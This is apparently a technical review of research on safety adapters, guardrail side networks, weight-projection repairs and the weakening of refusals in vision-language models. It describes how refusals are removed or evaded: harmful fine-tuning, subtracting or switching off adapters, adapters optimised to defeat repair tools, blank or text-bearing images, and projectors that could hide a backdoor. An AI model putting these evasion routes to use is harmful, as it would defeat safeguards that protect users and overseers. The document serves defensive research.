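Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that full training changes more directions than refusal needs. They measured this with the stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … is

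(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank of a matrix is roughly the number of directions in which it acts strongly. Full training produced updates with a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers, while a rank-1 adapter can only have a stable rank of 1. The extra directions in full training's updates may disturb weights that the model needs for reasoning.

They worked the idea out for a simplified linear model that has learned one task and then learns another through an adapter of rank r. If the new task needs only rank s, and r is at least s, the loss on the old task is at most

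C · (r − s) / d

plus a term that is negligible when the data has little noise. C is the loss of a model that knows nothing about the old task, and d is the old task's stable rank. Suppose the adapter has two ranks more than it needs. With d = 118.5, the bound is 1.7% of C, but with d = 15.5 it is 13%. Spare rank does less damage when the old ability is spread over many directions.

The theory implies that adapters should lose their advantage when the ability being preserved is simpler than reasoning. They did lose it in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. This fits the theory, but the model is also much smaller and was evaluated on different tests, and nobody measured the stable rank of either ability. The proof also assumes that the old and new tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. Researchers disagree about whether safety can be separated from other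 abilities in this way, as discussed below.

### Safety adapters that run beside the model

A LoRA alters the activations of the model it modifies. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, leave the model's own computation untouched. The main model processes the text as usual, and a much smaller network alongside it reads the activations from every layer. This side network can have either of two outputs. One is a score for how likely the text is to be unsafe. The other is a set of scores for the next token, which the system blends with the main model's scores:

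next-token probabilities = softmax[λ·z_model + (1 − λ)·z_adapter]

Softmax is the standard function for turning scores into probabilities, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator can change at any time. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins an answer and one that begins a refusal, and the model scores them 4 and 1 while the adapter scores them 0 and 3. At λ = 1, only the model's scores count, and the chance of a refusal is about 5%. At λ = 0.5, the blended scores are 2 and 2, so the chance of a refusal is 50%. At λ = 0, the chance is about 95%.

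As a detector, the side network competes with guard models, which are separate models that check prompts and responses. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for detectors attached to Qwen2.5-7B. It includes a linear probe, the simplest version of the adapter, for comparison.

| Detector | Extra computation | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe responses | Errors in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
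| Separate model, 25 million parameters | low | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | almost none | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Side network | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate model, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The side network did at least as well as a full-sized guard model, which doubles the computation, except when the main model was Mistral or Gemma. With those models it fell slightly behind, for example scoring 0.89 against 0.93 on summaries with Gemma. It added about 5% to the running time in a timing test. The probe's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from reading a large model's activations, regardless of the design of the module that reads them.

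To test the blending, Krishna and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. They combined a detector with a second side network trained on human preferences between answers. If the detector classified a prompt as safe, the system used the main model alone (λ = 1). Otherwise, it used the second side network alone (λ = 0). The StrongREJECT score, which is higher for more harmful answers, fell from 0.58 to 0.04, and safe responses to 100 other harmful requests rose from 15% to 74%. An ordinary safety LoRA also reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.04, with 66% safe responses, but it cut the model's conversation score from 7.07 to 6.37 out of 10, while the combined system cut it only to 6.89. The two side networks together added less than 2% to the computation.

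Some of the fall in the StrongREJECT score may not come from refusals, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful answers and the small adapter writes poorly without the main model's help. A larger version, which trains copies of the model's last two layers, writes much better. With the same detector, it kept the conversation score at 7.07 but was less safe, at 0.11 and 55%. Both versions depend on the detector, because a harmful prompt that it misses goes straight to a model with no safety training.

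### Repairing an adapter with a projection

Other methods try to undo or prevent the damage that ordinary adapters do to safety. Several start from the weight changes that turned a plain text predictor into a safety-trained chat model. In Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, these changes are the alignment matrix,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The method keeps only the part of an adapter's update that lies along the directions in V. If ΔW = BA is the update, the repaired version is

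ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW

Safe LoRA does this only in layers where the original and projected updates point in sufficiently different directions, as measured by their cosine.

For example, if a weight matrix has one input and two outputs, V and ΔW are each a pair of numbers. Suppose V = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and ΔW = (2, −1).

1. The overlap is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4.
2. The part of the update along V is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32).
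3. The rest is (2, −1) − (0.24, 0.32) = (1.76, −1.32).
4. The update has length √5, or about 2.24, so the cosine is 0.4 / 2.24 = 0.18.

Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 in one experiment. At that threshold, Safe LoRA would repair this layer by replacing (2, −1) with (0.24, 0.32), which is less than a fifth as long.

For speed, the team normally replaced the exact formula with VVᵀΔW/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. The two formulas agree here because ‖V‖ = 1. If alignment training had moved the weights a tenth as far, making V = (0.06, 0.08), the exact formula would give the same answer, but the fast one would give (0.024, 0.032). The fast version therefore changes the size of the update as well as its direction.

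Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 3% to 96%. Projecting every layer brought the rate back to 3%. It also brought the model's conversation score back to 6.34, almost the original 6.31, so the projection may simply have erased most of the adapter.

A second experiment also trained the adapter on a useful task, mixing 100 harmful examples into 1,000 examples of dialogue summaries. The adapter raised the summary score from 34% to 51%, but attacks succeeded 45% of the time. Projecting seven layers, about 11% of those adapted, cut attack success to 9% and left the summary score at 50%. Both experiments counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. In the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same experiment required projecting about 35% of the layers, and attack success fell from 21% to 10%.

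SaLoRA, the method that Li, Si and colleagues proposed alongside their measurements of lost refusals, acts during training. It runs harmful prompts through the original model, finds the main directions in each layer's output, and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. The adapted layer then uses

W₀ + (I − UUᵀ)BA

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The fixed factor (I − UUᵀ) stops the adapter from writing anything along the safety directions. If the direction in the example were one of them, SaLoRA would keep (1.76, −1.32), exactly the part that Safe LoRA throws away. Safe LoRA confines the update to directions that alignment training used, and SaLoRA keeps it out of directions that safety depends on. They find their directions in different ways, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the two rationales are hard to combine.

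Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the poorly aligned part instead of deleting it. They keep the strongest directions in V, enough to account for 95% of its total squared size, and split the update into four blocks according to whether its inputs and outputs lie along those directions. The block that is aligned on both sides stays as it is. Every other block is divided by 1 + λ, where

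λ = E / (E_aligned + 0.05·E_total)

and E is the sum of the squared entries in a block. This λ has nothing to do with the blending strength in Apple's adapters.

The example has one input and therefore two blocks. The aligned block has E = 0.16 and the other has E = 4.84, so λ = 4.84 / (0.16 + 0.25) = 11.8. Dividing the other block, (1.76, −1.32), by 1 + λ = 12.8 and adding the aligned block gives (0.38, 0.22). A poorly aligned block shrinks most when it makes up most of the update.

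Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this training raised instruction-following accuracy from 74% to 83%, but it also raised attack success from 3% to 61%. CSULoRA reduced attack success to 2%, with accuracy at 79%. In Gemma-3-4B, it reduced attack success from 49% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

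### Learning the correction from examples

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed formula with neural weight translation, which trains a network to convert an unsafe adapter into a safe one. They trained the network on pairs of adapters in eight subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair was trained only on the subject, and the other on the subject plus examples of safe behaviour. The network takes the numbers in an unsafe adapter's thin matrices and outputs corrected ones, so whoever downloads an adapter can repair it without training data.

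The team found that two kinds of translator failed in opposite ways. A cautious one moved the weights about a quarter of the distance to the safe version and preserved expertise, but left more harmful answers. An aggressive one moved them further than the whole distance and made adapters for different subjects almost identical, which cost 23 percentage points of accuracy on average. The final system blends them, and a small network chooses the proportion g separately for each matrix:

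W_repaired = (1 − g)·W_cautious + g·W_aggressive

Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the blend cut average attack success from about 70% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Against PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt until one version works, attack success fell from 72% to 28% according to one of the judges. The results were weaker on 14 adapters that the team downloaded from Hugging Face, where the share of responses that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49% to 35% and two adapters got slightly worse.

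These experiments mostly used base models that had never learned to refuse, so the translator was adding refusals that the adapter's publisher could have trained in, rather than restoring ones that the adapter had removed. Anyone who has the data can do better with ordinary training on a mixture of subject and safety examples, which left the attack success rate at 2%.

Arazzi and colleagues also tested the geometric repairs and got much worse results than the repairs' inventors had reported. The table shows attack success after each repair.

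| Repair | Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Same study, Gemma-3-4B | Arazzi and colleagues, average over eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 54% or 71%* |
| Safe LoRA | 62% | 4% | 54%, from 71% |
| SaLoRA | 41% | 55% | 54%, from 54% |
| CSULoRA | 2% | 1% | 44%, from 54% |
| Neural weight translation | – | – | 10%, from 71% |

*54% for adapters on chat models and 71% for adapters on plain text predictors.

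Each team found that its own method worked best. The studies used different judges, and their adapters had lost safety for different reasons. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues repaired adapters damaged by a small amount of openly harmful data, while Arazzi and colleagues repaired adapters damaged by long training on specialist subjects. Even within one study, Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma but not at all on Llama. A good result for one of these repairs on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

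### Does safety have its own directions?

The geometric repairs assume that some set of directions in the weights is specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture that was 20% harmful, and compared the resulting weight updates with those from alignment or safety training.

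They first kept only the part of each update that lay along the main alignment directions. Mathematical and harmful updates overlapped with these directions to the same degree, and keeping them made both kinds of training more effective than keeping random directions did. For the mixed data, keeping half the directions in Qwen-2.5 3B gave these results:

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
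|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Main alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| Random directions | 64% | 1.57 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 |

This is close to what Safe LoRA does, and here it preserved more of the harm than a random choice of directions.

Next, the team deleted the alignment directions from the mixed update. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Compared with deleting random directions, accuracy fell faster and harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

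The third experiment compared the main directions of different updates, using a measure that is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. This is evidence against safety having its own directions, which alignment training and harmful training should share because one strengthens safety and the other weakens it. The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations from 5,000 prompts in each of several sets. Harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with other harmful prompts than with mathematical ones.

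The weight experiments are a serious problem for the stated rationale of Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace may be entangled with other learning. The activation experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The refusal direction is a difference between average activations, and two groups of activations can have different averages even if they vary along the same directions. Krishna and colleagues' linear probe also separated safe from unsafe prompts with an AUC of 0.90, so the activations must hold some linear information about safety.

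If there is no separate safety subspace, the repairs may work mainly by making the update smaller. In the two-dimensional example, Safe LoRA and CSULoRA both shorten it by about four fifths. Ding's results with paired adapters suggest that refusals fail only past a threshold. If that is right, and skill at a task grows gradually with the size of the update, shrinking the update could restore most refusals while losing only part of the skill. A matched control would multiply the whole adapter by a constant so that the update ends up the same size as after the repair. The main comparisons in both papers lack this control, so they can't separate the effect of changing the update's direction from the effect of shrinking it.

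Size alone can't easily explain every result. Ponkshe and colleagues compared equally large parts of an update and found that some directions had more effect than others, but on useful and harmful behaviour alike. The harmfulness scores also varied little, from roughly 1.5 to 2 on a five-point scale in the Qwen model above, so a selective effect would be hard to detect.

The objection weakens Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result much less. Their adapter only has to learn one small change that is enough to produce refusals, and such a change can exist even if safety also depends on many other weights. They also tried removing the part of the safety update that overlapped with the model's strongest existing directions. This lowered safety scores until they scaled up the rest of the update, so the update had been using some directions that the model also uses for other things.

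Neural weight translation calculates a new correction for each adapter, so it does not assume a fixed subspace. Arazzi and colleagues found that the corrections for different subjects were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028. Yet a repaired adapter moved the activations for harmful prompts much further along the refusal direction than those for harmless prompts. Many different weight changes may therefore produce a similar change in activations. But some of the difference between corrections could be training noise, because even the safe and unsafe adapters for the same subject had an average cosine of only 0.207. Training the same pair of safe and unsafe adapters twice, from different random starting points, would show how much of the difference is noise.

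### Removing a safety adapter

None of these methods stops someone who has the weights from subtracting a safety adapter or going back to the earlier model. The three models Xue and Mirzasoleiman started from are all public. With Apple's adapters, setting λ to 1 restores the original model's output exactly.

A developer can block this shortcut by never releasing the model without its safety update. The owner could still remove refusals by fine-tuning or by deleting the refusal direction, but both methods also work on models whose safety training changed every weight. None of these studies measures whether refusals from a rank-1 adapter are easier to remove with these methods than refusals from full training.

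Safety adapters therefore make the most sense when the person running the model wants it to be safe. A company that hosts a model can replace the adapter when a new jailbreak appears, without retraining the main model. Krishna and colleagues also recommend their design for models that run on users' own devices. It saves computation there, but a user who gains access to the weights could switch the adapter off.

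Repair tools have a different weakness, because the publisher of a harmful adapter may have a copy of the tool and design the adapter to resist it. Arazzi and colleagues tested this by optimising an adapter to cancel out the correction made by their own translator. After repair, the model answered 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% when the adapter had no such countermeasure. The tampering left a trace, because it moved the weights in roughly the opposite direction to the correction (average cosine −0.78), whereas genuine safety training moved them towards it (+0.53). But measuring that movement requires the adapter from before the tampering, which someone who downloads the finished file doesn't have.

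## How modality projectors work and why refusals weaken for images

Developers usually attach projectors to language models that have already learned to refuse harmful typed requests. The resulting vision-language model often answers the same requests when they come with a picture.

### From a picture to an answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B processes a picture x and a question q in four steps.

1. An image encoder, E, divides the picture into 576 patches and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The encoder is CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions.
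2. The projector, P, converts each of these into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length that the language model uses for words. The result is Z = P(E(x)).
3. The system looks up a vector for each token of the question, which gives T(q), and places the two side by side as [Z, T(q)].
4. The language model processes the whole sequence and generates an answer one token at a time.

Text tokens get their vectors from a fixed table, so the language model received only about 32,000 different input vectors during its safety training. A projected image vector can lie anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space.

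Developers typically train such a model in two stages. First they freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector on captioned pictures, minimising

L = −log p(caption | Z)

This rewards any Z that makes the right caption probable, whether or not Z resembles the vectors for the caption's words. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, using questions and answers about pictures.

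### Three ways to connect an encoder

LLaVA's projector is a two-layer perceptron that outputs one vector for every patch. InstructBLIP, another open model, instead uses 32 query vectors that are learned during training and then fixed. Each is used to compute a weighted mixture of the encoder's outputs, with more weight on patches that match the query. The language model therefore receives 32 image vectors no matter how detailed the picture is.

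IDEFICS, a third open model, uses cross-attention and never places image vectors in the text sequence. Extra layers inside the language model let each text activation h draw on the picture:

h_new = h + g · Attention(h, Z)

The gate g is a learned number that controls how much the picture contributes.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether the design affects how safety training carries over between text and pictures in three models, LLaVA, IDEFICS and InstructBLIP. They used unlearning, which here means training a model to refuse harmful requests while making its old harmful answers less probable. After unlearning on text, all three models gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of test pictures containing written requests, according to a safety classifier. Unlearning on pictures carried over less well to text. Out of 72 typed requests, LLaVA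 still gave harmful answers to 10, IDEFICS to 7 and InstructBLIP to 2.

Balaji and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's result to its 32-vector bottleneck, which forces pictures and text to interact closely. But the three models also differ in their encoders and training data, and only eight answers separate the best from the worst. The good result for text unlearning was also fragile, as up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour returned with 90 pictures in a wider range of styles.

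Many newer models don't use these designs. A survey of vision-language models by Li and colleagues lists Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Pixtral among those with a projector. It classes the open models Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 as single jointly trained networks, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Most of the experiments below used LLaVA-1.5 or similar models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures may not hold for today's leading systems.

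### The same question with and without a picture

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave three models 1,110 harmful questions from the VLSafe test set, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. They also replaced the picture with a blank one, added random noise to it, or substituted a written caption. Another language model judged the answers, and the table shows the share it judged unsafe.

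| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Question and caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Question and original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Question and blank picture | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Question and noisy picture | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |

A blank picture weakened refusals about as much as a real one, while a caption weakened them very little, so the picture's content can't explain most of the effect. The harmful request was in the text every time, and the model's weights were the same in every row.

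The effect is smaller on other tests. In *VLM-GUARD* (2025), adding a blank picture to 100 harmful questions raised LLaVA's attack success rate from 15% to 34%. For jailbreak prompts, the rate rose only from 42% with text alone to 46%.

Some pictures don't weaken refusals. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, used MM-SafetyBench, which moves the harmful part of a request from the text into the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 49.2% of the requests as text, 45.4% when a generated picture showed the harmful subject, and 69.3% when the picture contained the harmful words in writing. They identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases. Because the model already failed to refuse about half of the text requests, this test had less room than VLSafe to detect a loss of refusals.

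A gap between refusals for images and text also remains in newer systems. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) obtained harmful answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40.9% of requests encoded in pictures, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text.

### Where image vectors land

A common explanation for weaker refusals on images is the modality gap, the separation between image vectors and text vectors inside a model. Safety training teaches the language model to refuse when its activations fall in certain regions. If a picture pushes the activations outside those regions, the model may answer a request it would refuse as text.

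Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that LLaVA's image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared pictures with text of the same meaning and found that their activations also didn't line up in the layers that trigger refusals. Adding the text's activations to the picture's made the model safer.

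Zou and colleagues tested how pictures affect a model's internal signal of harm. They collected harmful and harmless requests with pictures, then made a text version of each by replacing the picture with a caption. At every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they trained a linear classifier to separate the harmful text versions from the harmless ones. In the middle layers, these classifiers were about 90% accurate on new text but only about 60% accurate on the versions with pictures. Most of the errors on the versions with pictures were harmful requests classified as safe. This happened to about 70% of the harmful requests, while only about 5% of the harmless ones were classified as harmful.

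Classifiers trained directly on the versions with pictures reached only about 65% accuracy. If a picture merely moved the information about harm to a different direction, a new linear classifier should have found it there. The low accuracy suggests that pictures make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, at least for a linear classifier.

To measure the movement towards "safe", Zou and colleagues defined two vectors from the activation h at the last input token:

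s = (average h for harmless text) − (average h for harmful text)

m = (average h with pictures) − (average h for the text versions)

The cosine between m and s is high when pictures move activations in the same direction as making a request harmless would. This cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank pictures also moved activations towards the harmless side.

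These cosines don't establish the cause, because the researchers grouped the requests by whether the model answered or refused them. The last token's activation helps determine how the answer begins, so it may differ between the two groups whatever caused the refusals.

In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) tested the explanation by replacing each image vector with the word vector closest to it in direction, so that the language model received only vectors from its ordinary text table. On 265 harmful requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 46.0% to 39.3%, and the other three models' rates fell by 6 to 16 percentage points. On 100 VLSafe questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell much more, from 78% to 40%.

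This is better evidence than a correlation, but the replacement also destroys most of the detail in a picture. Ding and colleagues show examples of offensive pictures becoming related harmful words, which the language model could then recognise. A control that moved each image vector equally far in a random direction would help separate the benefit of real word vectors from the effect of damaging the picture. The models remained far from safe even after the replacement.

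### Whether closing the gap restores refusals

Yang and colleagues compared about five models. They measured the gap between image and text vectors by how much their averages and spreads differ across all layers. The gap after the first training stage correlated at 0.78 with the finished model's unsafe rate, and the gap after visual instruction tuning correlated at 0.71.

A correlation of 0.78 across five independent models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.98. These models are not independent, because two versions of LLaVA-7B share one first-stage projector and two versions of LLaVA-13B share another. The 13B versions have a smaller gap than the 7B ones, but their larger language models could make them safer for other reasons.

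Yang and colleagues therefore also changed the gap directly, with a method called ReGap. It adds a penalty to the projector's first-stage training loss:

L_total = L + α · (average squared distance between image and text vectors)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ReGap reduced the final gap from 3.81 to 1.85 on the paper's logarithmic scale, the lowest of any model listed. The average unsafe rate over seven tests fell only from 50.4% to 44.8%. The underlying language model's rate was 12.4% on text alone, so ReGap removed about 15% of the difference between the two models.

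The results varied a lot between tests. ReGap cut the unsafe rate from 68.3% to 52.0% for harmful questions paired with related photographs, but it made almost no difference on FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as text in pictures. It helped two other models more, lowering the average unsafe rate from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's average covers only three tests, and most of its improvement came from pictures optimised to cause harmful answers.

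This is evidence that the gap causes some unsafe answers, but if overall distance were the main cause in LLaVA, such a large reduction should have helped more. MoCa, another method for bringing image and text vectors closer together, lowered LLaVA's average by only 2.4 points. Even a small gap may leave activations on the wrong side of the boundary between refusing and answering, because the safety signal depends on particular directions and the average distance covers all directions.

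Other methods correct activations inside the language model. Liu and colleagues estimate the effect of having a picture by comparing a question alone with the same question beside a meaningless picture:

h_corrected = h_picture + α · (h_text − h_blank)

With α = 1, the per-question version cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, while accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. The drop in the unsafe rate is large, but for a blank picture the formula gives h_text, the activation from the question alone. VLSafe's pictures are irrelevant to its questions, so this test is close to running the model without pictures. The science score is better evidence that the model can still use pictures after the correction.

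ShiftDC, a method from Zou and colleagues, changes less of the activation. It generates a caption for the picture, computes the difference between the picture's activation and the caption's, and subtracts from the picture's activation only the part of that difference that lies along s. Suppose s = (1, 0), the caption's activation is (−2, 1) and the picture's is (1, 3). The difference is (3, 2), of which (3, 0) lies along s. Subtracting (3, 0) from the picture's activation gives (−2, 3), which restores the safety signal and keeps the rest of the picture's contribution.

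*VLM-GUARD* also uses a safety direction from the language model, but it increases the signal for any request that the model's activations indicate is harmful. The table compares unsafe or unrefused answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Study | What it changed | Test | Picture, before | Picture, after | Text alone, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | projector's first-stage training | average of seven | 50.4% | 44.8% | 12.4% |
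| Liu and colleagues | activations, towards text | VLSafe | 61.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | activations, along s | written words in pictures | 69.3% | 39.7% | 49.2% |
| *VLM-GUARD* | activations, along safety directions | blank pictures | 34% | 6% | 15% |

The tests and judges differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. *VLM-GUARD* also cut unsafe answers to text-only requests from 15% to 4%, so it makes refusals more likely in general rather than just undoing the effect of a picture. ShiftDC is more informative because it targets only the movement caused by the picture, and it increased false alarms on harmless requests by at most 1.6 points. Its success supports the view that movement along the safety direction causes unsafe answers, but doesn't show that the projector is the best place to prevent that movement.

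### Damage from visual instruction tuning

The rival explanation is that visual instruction tuning weakens the language model's own refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues made an early case for this in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) by giving language models the same text-only prompts before and after visual tuning. A literature review in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) mentions both explanations.

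Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, failed to refuse 3.3% of harmful AdvBench requests before tuning and 6.5% afterwards. On the harmful questions in XSTest, which also tests over-refusal, its failure rate rose from 9.5% to 26.5%. MiniGPT-v2's failure rate on AdvBench rose from 0% to 19.0%. The tuned models also answered more harmless questions that sound dangerous, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

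A safety classifier flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data. When Zong and colleagues retrained the 7B model without them, the XSTest figure fell only to 22.5%, well above Vicuna's 9.5%.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed flagged text and pictures from the data before tuning Llama-2-chat-7B, which started with stronger refusals than most models of its time. The rate of harmful answers to typed requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On tests with pictures, the tuned model's rate was 96.2%. Visual tuning can therefore seriously weaken refusals even with filtered data, much as adapter training on harmless instructions sometimes does.

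The damage from tuning can be measured by comparing a model's answers to text-only questions before and after tuning, since no picture shifts the activations. Testing the tuned model with and without a picture then shows the picture's effect, because the weights stay the same. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the picture's effect is much larger than the effect of tuning on VLSafe, where the tuned model gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of questions without pictures. In Lee and colleagues' model, tuning alone caused a large loss of safety.

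The two explanations can also interact. Almost every picture in the tuning data comes with a harmless question and a helpful answer, so a model may learn to treat a picture as a cue to answer. It would then refuse typed requests normally and fail only with pictures, which is the pattern Liu and colleagues found. Keeping the weights fixed during the test doesn't rule this out, because they already contain what the model learned in tuning.

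*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of safety damage that text-only tests miss. Researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on harmful data using a rank-8 adapter. Its misalignment score was 1.19 on text alone, close to the original model's, but 39.12 with images. If a vision-language model still refuses harmful typed requests after fine-tuning, that is therefore only weak evidence that its safety is intact.

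MiniGPT-4 offers a cleaner test because its developers trained only the projection layer and kept the language model frozen. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in it as in LLaVA. Linear classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests about 90% of the time in text and 65% with pictures. Damage to the language model's weights can't explain that result, although the projector may have learned to encourage answers.

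Lee and colleagues trained a visually tuned model based on Tulu-2-7B on human preferences about safety. Training on text-only preferences cut the rate of harmful answers to typed requests from 64.7% to 40.9%, but the rate for requests with pictures fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Training on preferences that included pictures cut the two rates to 19.5% and 14.0%. If the only problem were a general loss of refusals, restoring them in text should have helped more with pictures. Balaji and colleagues' text unlearning did carry over to pictures, at least on its main test, so whether safety training in text also protects against requests with pictures depends partly on the training method.

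Zong and colleagues' remedy was VLGuard, a dataset of 2,000 images with about 3,000 safe and unsafe instructions and suitable answers. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard and found an unsafe rate on VLSafe between 0.2% and 2.0%, depending on whether the VLGuard training came after visual tuning or was mixed into it.

Lee and colleagues found larger side effects with the same data. Training on VLGuard after visual tuning reduced harmful answers to 0.7% both with and without pictures. But refusals of harmless questions rose from 19.6% to 73.2%, slightly above the original Llama model's 68.0%, and performance collapsed on one of three tests of picture understanding. Mixing VLGuard into visual tuning avoided both problems and cut harmful answers with pictures to 3.1%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 44.8% of text-only requests. This repaired refusals for pictures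 but left most of the damage to text refusals, so developers need to test and repair both.

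## What training only the projector can change

Visual instruction tuning changes the projector and the language model together, so it can't show what changing the projector alone would do. In several studies from 2026, researchers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector between them.

### Giving a frozen language model sight

GLM-5.2 is an open language model with 743 billion parameters that can't process pictures. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected it to the image encoder of another open model, Kimi K2.6, through a projector with about 50 million parameters, or 0.007% of the language model's size. They trained the projector on 131,072 conversations about pictures and then on mathematics problems presented as images.

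The text of a question about a picture often gives away part of the answer, so the team also asked every question without its picture.

| Test | Guessing | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (hard university-level questions) | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| MMMU (an easier version) | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| BLINK, one picture | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, several pictures | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

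Access to the pictures raised the MMMU-Pro score by 14.5 percentage points. The same approach reached 56.9% with an unrelated language model of 550 billion parameters. It helped little on questions that compare several pictures, because no training example contained more than one. Nearly half of GLM-5.2's responses to those questions contained no usable answer.

Projector training can also target a single skill. The team trained the finished projector further on 1,000 examples of one visual skill, matching points between two pictures. Accuracy on that skill rose from 26% to 56%, while the combined score on the other 13 BLINK tasks rose from 42% to 46%. When they repeated this for eight other skills, the combined score on the remaining tasks never fell by more than 0.2 points. Training a projector can therefore change one behaviour sharply with no visible harm to the rest, which is as useful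 for hiding a backdoor as for honest development.

### Switching off reasoning from outside

Many recent models write out their reasoning in a separate block before they answer. In the first stage of projector training, the example answers left this block empty. Lee and colleagues found that language models connected to the trained projector then often skipped their reasoning, even though their own weights hadn't changed. The measurements come from four smaller Qwen3 models, not from GLM-5.2. The table shows their MMMU-Pro results with reasoning mode on.

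| Language model | Responses with any reasoning, after the first stage | Score after the first stage | Score after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 44.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 44.4% | 43.4% |

The second stage restored reasoning at every size. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, and gave no reward to responses with an empty reasoning block.

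The language model receives the projector's output as part of its input, so a projector can work like a hidden instruction in the prompt. Lee and colleagues argue that a stronger prompt could override it, and that any guarantee about behaviour trained into a projector is therefore weak. Their results only partly support this. In the two larger models, switching on reasoning mode restored reasoning in most responses. In the two smaller ones it usually didn't, so the projector sometimes overrides the prompt. Nobody has run the equivalent test on refusals in these models.

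### Whether concepts arrive with the picture

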